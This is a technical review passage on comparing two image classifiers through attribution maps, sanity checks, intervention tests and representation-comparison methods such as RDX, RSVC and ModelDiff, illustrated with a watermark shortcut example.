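Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of the logit from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Suppose model A gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "sunflower" and 2 for "tulip", with or without a watermark. Let $g$ be 3 when the watermark is present and 0 otherwise. Model B's logits are then 8 and 5 with the watermark and 5 and 2 without it, and both models give "sunflower" a probability of 0.95 in every case. Hiding the watermark lowers B's sunflower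 logit by 3 and leaves A's unchanged. A comparison based on logits would therefore rank the watermark as the largest difference between the models, even though their probabilities are always the same.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could differ in this way by accident. The shift may be modest in practice. They show that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is $P_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the final layer's class weights, and the shared part of the logits depends on the random average the weights started with. But the loss does not remove this shared part, so it is better to explain a score in which $g$ cancels.

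| Score explained | If all logits double | If every logit gains $g(x)$ | Does it flatten when the model is confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | attributions double | attributions change | no |
| Difference between two logits | attributions double | no change | no |
| Probability | attributions change unevenly | no change | yes |
| Logarithm of the probability | attributions change unevenly | no change | yes, near 1 |
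| Log-odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$ | attributions roughly double | no change | no |

Log-odds seem a reasonable choice for comparing two classifiers when they are computed directly from the logits and divided by one number per model. If the question concerns two particular classes, the difference between their logits also works.

Researchers disagree about which score gives the best maps for a single model. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) has a theorem in favour of probabilities for Grad-CAM. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $c$, before the method removes negative values, the map for the probability is

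$$P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

so anything that all the class maps share drops out, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for Integrated Gradients but think that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, because its gradients vanish when the model is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite on both counts: Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. None of this settles which score to use for comparing models, where a shared shift does damage that a test on one model would not show.

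The reference image can also make attributions differ between equivalent models. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for every handwritten digit, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients gives them different maps when the reference is zero, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. The difference disappears when the reference is a black image for both. Classifiers from different suppliers often scale their inputs differently, so it is easy to give them different reference images by mistake.

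### Two cues when one is enough

Using probabilities causes a separate problem when a picture contains redundant evidence. In the next example, both models start from log-odds of −3 for "sunflower" and add 5 when they detect a watermark. The only difference is that petals add 5 for model A and 2 for model B.

| Probability of "sunflower" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Petals and watermark | 0.999 | 0.982 |
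| Petals only | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Drop when the watermark is removed | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Watermark only | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Rise when the watermark is added to a picture without petals | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both models give the watermark the same weight. It adds 5 to the log-odds of "sunflower" in each, so a watermark on a photograph of a tulip would mislead them equally. Removing it from photographs of sunflowers still lowers B's probability six times as much as A's, because the petals alone are enough to keep A's probability high.

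Redundancy also makes feature rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, so that one can stand in for another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They say that ranking such a pair amounts to a coin flip. If every sunflower image in the training set has a watermark, whether the flower or the watermark ranks higher could depend on the training run. They recommend averaging SHAP values over several models, which is consistent with the case for repeated training runs.

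### Maps from networks with random weights

An attribution method can also miss real differences because it responds more to the image than to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can do no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different.

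"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps change when a trained network's layers are replaced with random weights. The test used Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and smaller networks with images of digits and clothing. Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed however many layers were random. It would therefore give models A and B similar maps whatever evidence they used, so a mean attribution difference near zero would not show that they used the same evidence.

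Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. With the signs kept, however, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ explains much of this, because it depends only on the picture and so gives the map the picture's shape under any weights. Pooling absolute values of Integrated Gradients therefore partly means pooling the brightness of the images, which is the same for both models and hides differences between them.

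Later work disputes how much a failed randomization check shows about an attribution method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that Integrated Gradients fails with unsigned attributions and passes with signed ones, and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the result depends on the task. Its experiments include two networks trained on images that each contain a shape and a digit, one to name the shape and the other to name the digit. The maps highlighted the right object for each network, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the check. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not show that the method ignores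 weights in general.

The shape-and-digit experiment is the most encouraging of these for model comparison, because it compares two models on the same pictures and the difference in the evidence they use is known. But that difference is about as large as it could be. Two classifiers with the same task usually differ in how much weight they give to several cues, which is harder to detect.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses, because a method could respond strongly to the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the maps of a transformer called HiT and finds that they change when the weights are random. It takes this to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions, which does not follow from the result.

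### Gradients that point to the wrong half of the picture

Whether gradients highlight useful pixels is a separate matter, and Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested it by retraining. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. They then made two new datasets, one that kept only the top $k$ percent of the pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, and trained a new network on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in test accuracy:

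$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If new networks reach 60% accuracy when trained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels and 45% when trained on only the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is 15 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on mostly blank images.

For ordinary networks, DiffROAR was positive on house numbers and roughly zero on clothing at most values of $k$. For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients carried more information about the class than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, DiffROAR was mostly positive and rose with the strength of the attacks used in training.

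A retrained network does not necessarily use the same pixels as the original, and the pattern of blanked-out pixels can reveal the class. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the pixels that determine the class are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they all relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks fell on both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks fell only on the digit.

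Someone comparing these networks by their gradients would wrongly conclude that the standard one relies partly on the background. The difference between the maps measures the quality of the gradients. The same mistake could occur in any comparison of a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one.

Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage: a network's gradient on one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of standard networks fell on the digit too. For a simplified version of the dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that a solution of the kind training should converge to has equally large gradients at every position where the signal can occur, and zero gradients where it never does. The gradient is arguably correct here, because a mark in the empty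 position would affect the network's score. But sensitivity to what might appear there doesn't show the user what the network used in this picture.

IMACS should be less vulnerable, because its final scores come from blurring segments, and blurring the pattern would change the model's output little. Its gradient screening could still fill some of its five places with such segments. Shah and colleagues concentrated on plain gradients, so the size of the problem for the guided path method in IMACS is unknown.

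### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A pooled comparison is most valuable when it reveals a shortcut that the user didn't know to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. They trained some models on images in which one class carried a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to that class, and measured the percentage that it then assigned to it. They required more than 85% for a shortcut model and less than 10% for a normal one.

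They then compared maps by structural similarity, as Black and colleagues did for retrained networks. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the models estimate the age of the bones:

| Maps compared | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
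| Both models' maps of tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both models' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

At least for input gradients, a normal model's maps resemble the tag almost as much as the maps of a model that depends on the tag. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues found for watermarks. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

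The last row matters most for unknown shortcuts because it simulates a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. But the similarity values for the first two methods are low, so the two models' maps did differ. Without knowing how similar the maps of two normal models would be, we can't tell whether 0.37 reflects the shortcut or ordinary retraining noise. On clothing images, Black and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.25 between two models trained with the same recipe.

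Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw no explanations gave the shortcut model a median of 4. Those who saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts, and gave the normal model 4. The maps may have made them slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. People who had received the warning and saw scores for concepts that included the shortcut were the only group to reject it, with a median of 2. A side-by-side comparison pooled over a dataset might have helped the participants, but they judged only one model at a time.

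Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps do contain the information but people fail to see it. They first show that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a made-up test, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, while a perfect heatmap scored 1. They instead train a classifier to tell from a map whether it came from a shortcut model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones with different starting weights. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

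| Planted signal | Simple flat shapes (dSprites) | Rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

These figures are for Integrated Gradients. On the 3D scenes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even for images from other classes that lacked the signal and whose maps don't look suspicious to a person. Retraining noise cannot explain this, because the researchers tested the classifier on networks that were not used to train it.

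However, this result does not give users a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from 70 models that were known to have this exact shortcut. Someone comparing two image classifiers without such a collection has only the pictures, so their situation is closer to that of the 200 participants.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove more generally that a user who tries to infer a model's behaviour from its Integrated Gradients or SHAP attributions may do no better than by guessing at random. The theorem applies to these and any other attribution methods that have the completeness property and are also linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two scores are the sums of their attributions. It also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition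 that neural networks easily meet.

For example, let $w$ be the visibility of a watermark, from 0 when it is absent to 1 as it appears in the photograph. Both models give the photograph a score of 0 without the watermark and 2 with it. Model A's score rises steadily with $w$ and would keep rising if the mark were bolder. Model B's score rises to 3 when the mark is half visible, then falls to 2. Since $w$ is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 2 for both models. But if the mark becomes slightly fainter than in the photograph, A's score falls and B's rises.

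Here, the attribution correctly measures how much the score changes if the watermark disappears altogether. It can mislead when people use it to infer something else, such as how the model responds to a fainter mark or to the same mark on a tulip. The theorem shows that such failures can happen, and does not imply that attributions are usually useless. On their poster for the paper, Bilodeau and colleagues report that the theorem applies to neural networks on real data. They also prove that once the question is concrete, such as whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, running the model on many altered inputs can do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

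In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) examined a vision transformer that identifies mineral grains from two photographs of the same slice of rock, one in plane-polarised and one in cross-polarised light. Five attribution methods gave visibly different maps for the same grains. To see which was right, the researchers deleted the regions that each method ranked highest in 30 grains and compared the effect with deleting regions in random order. The differences ranged from −0.043 to 0.057, and all 41 confidence intervals included zero. Thirty grains are too few to show that the maps are no better than chance, but the study gives no reason to trust any of them.

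A cruder alteration gave a much clearer result. Wood and colleagues replaced one whole photograph at a time with its average colour and measured how much the probability of the true class fell, using 706 grains that the network had classified correctly. The probability fell by an average of 0.42 when they replaced the cross-polarised view and 0.28 when they replaced the plane-polarised one. The cross-polarised view mattered more in 20 of 25 categories. They had no uncertainty estimates for single categories, so the small differences may be noise, but the overall pattern seems robust.

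### Testing a difference by changing the images

It therefore makes sense to treat a difference on a cluster as a hypothesis and to test it by intervention, which means changing the suspected feature and watching both models' outputs. If the difference concerns a watermark, the test could go as follows:

1. Collect images without the watermark from every class, leaving out any that either model saw in training.
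2. Make two copies of each image. Put the watermark on one, and a different word of the same size and brightness in the same place on the other.
3. Run both models on all three versions, and record the label and the log-odds of the suspected class.
4. For each model, subtract the effect of the other word from the effect of the watermark.
5. Repeat in reverse on images that carry the watermark. Remove it from one copy, and alter an equally large area elsewhere in the other.

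For an image $x$, its copy with the watermark $x^{w}$ and its copy with the other word $x^{o}$, the effect under model $M$ is

$$D_M(x) = \bigl[s_M(x^{w}) - s_M(x)\bigr] - \bigl[s_M(x^{o}) - s_M(x)\bigr] = s_M(x^{w}) - s_M(x^{o})$$

where $s_M$ is the log-odds. The comparison between the models is the average of $D_B(x) - D_A(x)$ over the images. The original image cancels out of the formula, but it is still needed to count how many labels change. Here are invented results for 200 photographs of other flowers, none of which either model labels "sunflower" at first:

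| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "sunflower" with the watermark | 3 | 120 |
| Labelled "sunflower" with the other word | 2 | 10 |
| Average rise in log-odds with the watermark | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Average rise in log-odds with the other word | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The watermark itself raises B's log-odds by 3.7 and does not change A's. The other word accounts for a small part of B's response, so B also reacts slightly to text in general.

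The label counts are useful because neither doubling the logits nor adding $g(x)$ to all of them changes a label. But the counts also depend on how close each image was to the boundary between classes, so a model can respond to the watermark without changing many labels. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging altered images by probabilities or accuracy rather than by logits alone, because adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. Logits make poor scores for attribution for the same reason. Log-odds also avoid this problem.

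Adding the watermark to images of other classes is more informative than removing it from sunflower images. As the example with two cues showed, removing it may barely change a confident model's output, because the petals are enough to identify a sunflower. A tulip has no sunflower petals to hide the watermark's effect.

If the models also respond differently in this test, they use the watermark differently. If they respond equally, the difference in attribution probably came from the scale of the logits, the choice of score, the way credit was shared with other features, or the use of separate samples. If neither responds, the attributions may be misleading, or the watermark may matter only in combination with something that the test images lack. The test applies only to these two networks, so a claim about their training recipes would still require training several networks with each recipe.

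The same approach can also be used for features that are harder to paste, such as the greenery in the satellite images, but the edits are then less clean. A related intervention is to test one network on the regions selected for another, which can be done without having to name a feature.

### When the altered image is the problem

As the flatworm photograph showed, a model's output may change only because an altered picture looks strange. When Shah and colleagues computed DiffROAR without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent across architectures, especially when only a few pixels remained. Retraining isn't an option here because the user wants to know about the two models as they are. The control copy partly addresses the problem. If the other word or the altered patch elsewhere changes the score as much as the watermark does, the effect comes from the editing.

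Blurring leaves colours in place, as with the greenery, and can itself act as a cue. If a model has learned the blurred-background shortcut, blurring an irrelevant piece of background would raise the class score, so that piece would get a negative Shapley value. Replacing a region with its average colour, as Wood and colleagues did, removes both texture and edges, so we can't tell which of the two the network needed.

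Image-editing software can fill the gap left by a removed watermark with something plausible, but the filling is a guess. If it puts grass there and model A relies on grass, A's score changes for a reason unrelated to the watermark. The two models may also differ in how sensitive they are to faint traces of editing. Repeating the test with several kinds of filling helps, because an effect that appears with only one may come from the filling. Where possible, adding the feature to clean originals is better, as is finding real photographs that differ in little else, such as the same X-ray before and after the hospital printed its tag on it.

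## When is it better to compare internal features or training data?

An attribution shows which region of an image a classifier used, but not which property of that region mattered, such as the colour or texture of the greenery in the satellite images. It also doesn't show where a behaviour came from, such as which training images led model B to use a watermark.

Comparing the models' internal features or their use of training data can fill these gaps. Older comparisons of internal features mostly gave one number for how similar two networks are. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) points out that such studies mainly establish whether models overlap and leave open which properties they share. Newer methods produce sets of pictures that a person can inspect.

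### Images that only one model groups together

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, introduce RDX, which finds groups of images that model A treats as similar and model B does not. The two models' embeddings lie in different spaces, so RDX compares the distances between images instead:

1. Run both models on the same images and record the embeddings.
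2. For each image $i$ and each model, rank all other images by their distance from $i$. The nearest one has rank 1.
3. Compare the ranks $r_A(i,j)$ and $r_B(i,j)$ of every pair of images with the formula below.
4. Convert the results into link strengths and apply spectral clustering, as SpRAy does with heatmaps.
5. Discard the cluster with the weakest links, where the models differ least, and show up to nine images from each of the others.
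6. Swap A and B and repeat.

The formula in the third step is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A(i,j)-r_B(i,j)}{\min\bigl(r_A(i,j),\,r_B(i,j)\bigr)}\right)$$

$G$ is negative when two images are closer together in A than in B. Dividing by the smaller rank makes rank differences among near neighbours count most. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.1 and an image has rank 1 in A and 101 in B, $G$ is about −1 and the link strength $\exp(-5G)$ is about 148. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the gap is also 100, but $G$ is only −0.02 and the link strength is 1.1.

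Before comparing embeddings, the user can apply a linear transformation that makes one model's embeddings as similar as possible to the other's. The remaining differences are less likely to come from the models encoding the same information in different ways.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on pairs of models with known differences. They compared it with four methods that analyse each model separately: k-means, principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. The last three represent an embedding as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called concepts, and illustrate each concept with the images that have the largest weights for it.

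The first test compared an early stage (94% accuracy) and a late stage (98%) of one network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. Matrix factorisation and k-means showed practically the same digits for both stages, because they pick the clearest examples of each concept or cluster and both stages handle those well. The sparse autoencoder even made the early stage look better organised. RDX showed untidy 3s, 5s and 8s that only the early stage placed close together.

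Another pair of networks learned from upright and upside-down digits, one with the same label for both versions of a digit and the other with separate labels. RDX showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. In similar tests, at most two of the six image sets from k-means or factorisation were related to the planted difference.

The researchers also described each bird photograph with 112 scores for named features and deleted the "spotted wing" score from one copy of the data. In that copy, RDX found groups that mixed birds with spotted wings and birds with plain wings. Factorisation gave almost the same unrelated groups of birds for both copies.

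RDX also had the best numerical score, which is the share of image pairs in a displayed set that are closer together in the model the set is meant to describe than in the other model. But RDX selects images by nearly the same criterion, and the researchers chose $\gamma$ to raise this score on one comparison from each group. The planted differences are therefore better evidence, though most are quite large.

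RDX compared two models whose differences were not known in advance, DINO and its successor DINOv2, on ImageNet photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and white-cheeked gibbons, while several of DINO's groups reflected the setting, such as siamangs on grass or various primates behind fencing. Simple classifiers trained on each model's embeddings were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2. This resembles the case of the two horse detectors, but nobody showed that either classifier here relied on the fences.

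Kondapaneni and colleagues used maple photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sightings of plants and animals, to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist images. Only the fine-tuned version had well-separated groups for red maples and silver maples in autumn colours. Yet classifiers trained on either model's embeddings did reasonably well on both groups, so the difference may not matter for identifying the species. In a group of young trees near rocks and water, the fine-tuned version's classifier was right on eight of nine images and the original's on four. Nine images are too few to establish much, and the researchers acknowledge that RDX still needs a better link to performance.

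RDX requires no training and took 33 seconds on 5,000 bird images, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of images. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) proposes a similar method that subtracts one model's table of pairwise similarities from the other's and finds the groups from the main eigenvectors of the difference.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

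RDX compares whole images and ignores the final classification step. An earlier method by the same researchers, RSVC, uses patches and tests whether a difference affects the predicted labels. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extract the concepts separately for each class and model. For model B, they take images that B assigned to the class, cut each into 16 patches and run the enlarged patches through B. The activations of one layer form a table $H_B$ with a row for each patch, which they factorise:

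$$H_B \approx U_B W_B$$

Each of the ten rows of $W_B$ is a concept, and $U_B$ records how strongly each patch shows it. The patches with the largest values illustrate the concept.

Matching A's concepts with B's one by one could be misleading. If A has one concept for a dog's ears and snout and B has a separate concept for each, neither of B's would match well, although both models encode the same information. RSVC instead fits a linear regression that predicts B's concept values from all of A's activations in the layer, using patches from images that either model assigned to the class. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on new images. A score near 1 means A's layer contains the information, while a score near 0 means the regression could not predict the concept from that layer.

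The user then looks at the patches where the prediction was much too high or too low. In one example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and too low for people around gym equipment, so the transformer apparently lacked a separate feature for hands lifting weights. Attribution maps could easily highlight the same arms and barbell for both models.

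RSVC can also help separate colour from other properties. The researchers compared a network trained on birds and cars with one trained only on birds, whose final layer they later retrained to classify both. The network trained on both had a concept for the racing stripe of one car model. The network trained only on birds had concepts for orange cars and yellow cars, largely regardless of the car model. However, the researchers picked the examples that were easiest to interpret.

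RSVC estimates each concept's importance to the predictions by applying Integrated Gradients to the concept values instead of the pixels. It then replaces one column of $U_B$ with values predicted from A, rebuilds the activations and passes them through B's final layer. As a baseline, it does the same with values predicted from B's own activations. If the values from A change the predictions more than the baseline does, the part of the concept that A lacks matters to B.

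Replacing an important concept generally changed the predictions more when the match was poorer. Replacing unimportant concepts had almost no effect on the logits. These results are stronger evidence than a low similarity score alone, but the test uses artificial activations, which can cause the same kind of problems as artificially edited images.

Kondapaneni and colleagues used a harder control that the IMACS flower study lacked. They trained two networks on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square at a random position. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider. In the second's, it appeared on half of the images of every species, so it carried no information about the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The first network had a pink-square concept, whose similarity score was about zero when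 compared with the second network. Two other eider concepts, for the plumage and for water, still matched well. Because both networks saw the square in training, exposure to it does not explain the difference.

RSVC also has a partial baseline for retraining noise. Two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, so a score somewhat below 1 is normal even for models that should be equivalent. The average was 0.80 between DINO and a network pretrained by another method, MAE, after both were fine-tuned on birds. The number of concepts also matters, since requesting more produced disproportionately many poor matches.

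### Which training images a prediction depends on

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare two training recipes by the training images that their predictions depend on. They train thousands of networks with each recipe, each on a random half of the training set, and record every network's margin on each test image $x$. The margin measures how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of its closest rival. A linear regression then predicts the margin from the set $S'$ of training images used:

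$$\text{margin}(x, S') \approx \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[i \in S']$$

The indicator is 1 if training image $i$ was in the set and 0 otherwise, so $\theta_i(x)$ estimates how much that image contributes to the prediction on $x$. The list of weights is called a datamodel. Entry $i$ refers to the same training image under both recipes, whereas a given coordinate of an embedding can represent different features under each.

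The next step scales each list to length 1 and removes from B's list whatever lies in the direction of A's:

$$\theta_{B\setminus A} = \theta_B - (\theta_A\cdot\theta_B)\,\theta_A$$

Suppose only two training photographs matter for a test image, a sunflower with a watermark and one without. B's weights for them are (0.8, 0.6) and A's are (0, 1). The product $\theta_A\cdot\theta_B$ is 0.6, so subtracting $0.6\,\theta_A$ from $\theta_B$ leaves (0.8, 0), which is B's dependence on the watermarked photograph.

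Principal component analysis finds the combinations of training images that account for most of these remainders across the test set. ModelDiff displays the test images that best fit each combination. A person looks for a feature these images share, adds it to other test images and measures how the predictions change, as in the intervention tests described earlier. Shah, Park and colleagues averaged the changes over 500 networks per recipe.

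| First recipe | Second recipe | Feature added | Class | Change in confidence, first recipe | Change in confidence, second recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | no augmentation | spider web | spider | +11% | +1% |
| Data augmentation | no augmentation | yellow polka dots | salamander | +14% | +2% |
| ImageNet pretraining | no pretraining | yellow square | land bird | −4% | +12% |
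| ImageNet pretraining | no pretraining | human face | land bird | +4% | −1% |
| Low learning rate, large batches | high learning rate, small batches | black-and-white patch | dog | +14% | +9% |
| Low learning rate, large batches | high learning rate, small batches | two rectangles | truck | +7% | +2% |

Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made the networks more sensitive to spider webs. Pretraining removed one shortcut and introduced another, weaker one. The black-and-white patch affected both of the last two recipes, so it hardly distinguishes them. The paper gives 11%, 13% and 15% for the spider web in different places, perhaps for different strengths of the pattern, so the direction of the effects seems more reliable than their exact size.

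The recipes in each pair differed in accuracy, so differences in the predicted labels could have produced these results. To check, the researchers kept only the test images that both recipes usually labeled the same way. Five of the six combinations of training images hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.977, but the one for human faces changed more, with a similarity of 0.740. ModelDiff can therefore find differences that a comparison of labels would miss.

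The main drawback is that the method requires training so many networks, with 50,000 or 120,000 per recipe in the case studies. On the bird dataset, 5,000 gave similar results, but that is still far beyond most budgets for large networks. Averaging over so many runs removes the quirks of single networks, and the method needs no access to their internal layers. However, its results describe training recipes, so they can't establish what one purchased network does.

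### Four methods and one watermark

The two flower classifiers from the IMACS experiment are a useful case for comparing these methods, because only classifier B was trained on watermarked sunflowers. Suppose the evaluation set has watermarks on half of the images in every class. Only the first row of the table describes a result that researchers have observed on these classifiers. The other rows are predictions, though the RSVC prediction is fairly safe given the pink-square experiment.

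| Method | Likely result | Additional training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered attributions (IMACS) | a cluster of watermarks with high attribution only under B | none | class scores, and gradients for the screening |
| RDX | marked flowers of several kinds that are close together only in B | none | embeddings from both models |
| RSVC | a watermark concept in B that A's activations cannot predict | none | activations and final layers |
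| ModelDiff | marked test images whose predictions depend on marked training sunflowers only under B | thousands of networks per recipe | training images and both recipes |

Clustered attributions are the obvious first choice when the evidence is in a definite place in the image. The watermark is one example, and the thumbnails show it directly. A user who can see only the models' class scores can still compute Shapley values without gradient screening, but can't use RDX or RSVC.

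RDX would suit a shortcut that has no outline, such as soft evening light, because it compares whole images. To find the watermark, the user would have to notice the word on flowers that may have other things in common. RDX could also miss the watermark if B's last layer places marked and unmarked sunflowers equally close together, because the marked ones would not form their own group even though the watermark can still affect the label.

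RSVC is better for finding out what B responds to. If the evaluation images also contain other printed words, the patches with high concept values could show whether B has learned this watermark or text in general. On ImageNet, RSVC took roughly 70 seconds per class on one graphics card (about 20 hours for 1,000 classes), so five flower classes would take minutes.

The similarity score can mislead if A encodes the watermark without using it. A network pretrained on ImageNet may well have features for text, so the regression could predict B's watermark concept from A's activations, and the models would appear to match. The user should also check A's own concepts and their importance to A's predictions.

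ModelDiff is worth the computation mainly when someone wants to change the training recipe or clean the training data, because it points to the watermarked sunflower images that caused the problem. It assumes that both recipes use the same training set, but these two models were trained on different ones. The user could treat adding the watermarks as part of recipe B, so that each training-set entry refers to the same photograph in both recipes. Training 5,000 networks per recipe, at one minute per network, would take about a week on one graphics card.

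If the evaluation set has no watermarked images, the first three methods cannot display one. ModelDiff might still show an unusual dependence on watermarked training images, but there is little reason to count on it. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a way of ranking training images by influence that takes less compute, and it did not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut either. They advise ranking training images using a test image that contains the signal, which requires the user to suspect that signal already.

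Their study, which compared this ranking with attributions and concept scores, is the closest to a direct comparison, but it did not include clustered attributions, RDX, RSVC or ModelDiff. No study appears to have run all four on the same pair of models. The RDX experiments did not include RSVC or ModelDiff, and the RSVC paper discusses ModelDiff without testing it.

Shah, Park and colleagues argue that saliency maps generally do not help to distinguish models. They cite Denain and Steinhardt (2022), who found in *Auditing Visualizations* that visualizations could detect starkly abnormal models but did poorly on subtler ones. This is a reason for caution about attributions, but it doesn't show that comparing features or training data works better.

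Researchers could run an inexpensive direct test by giving people the results of clustered attributions, RDX and RSVC for the same flower models, without telling them about the watermark, and counting how many find it with each method. They could add ModelDiff to the test on a smaller dataset.
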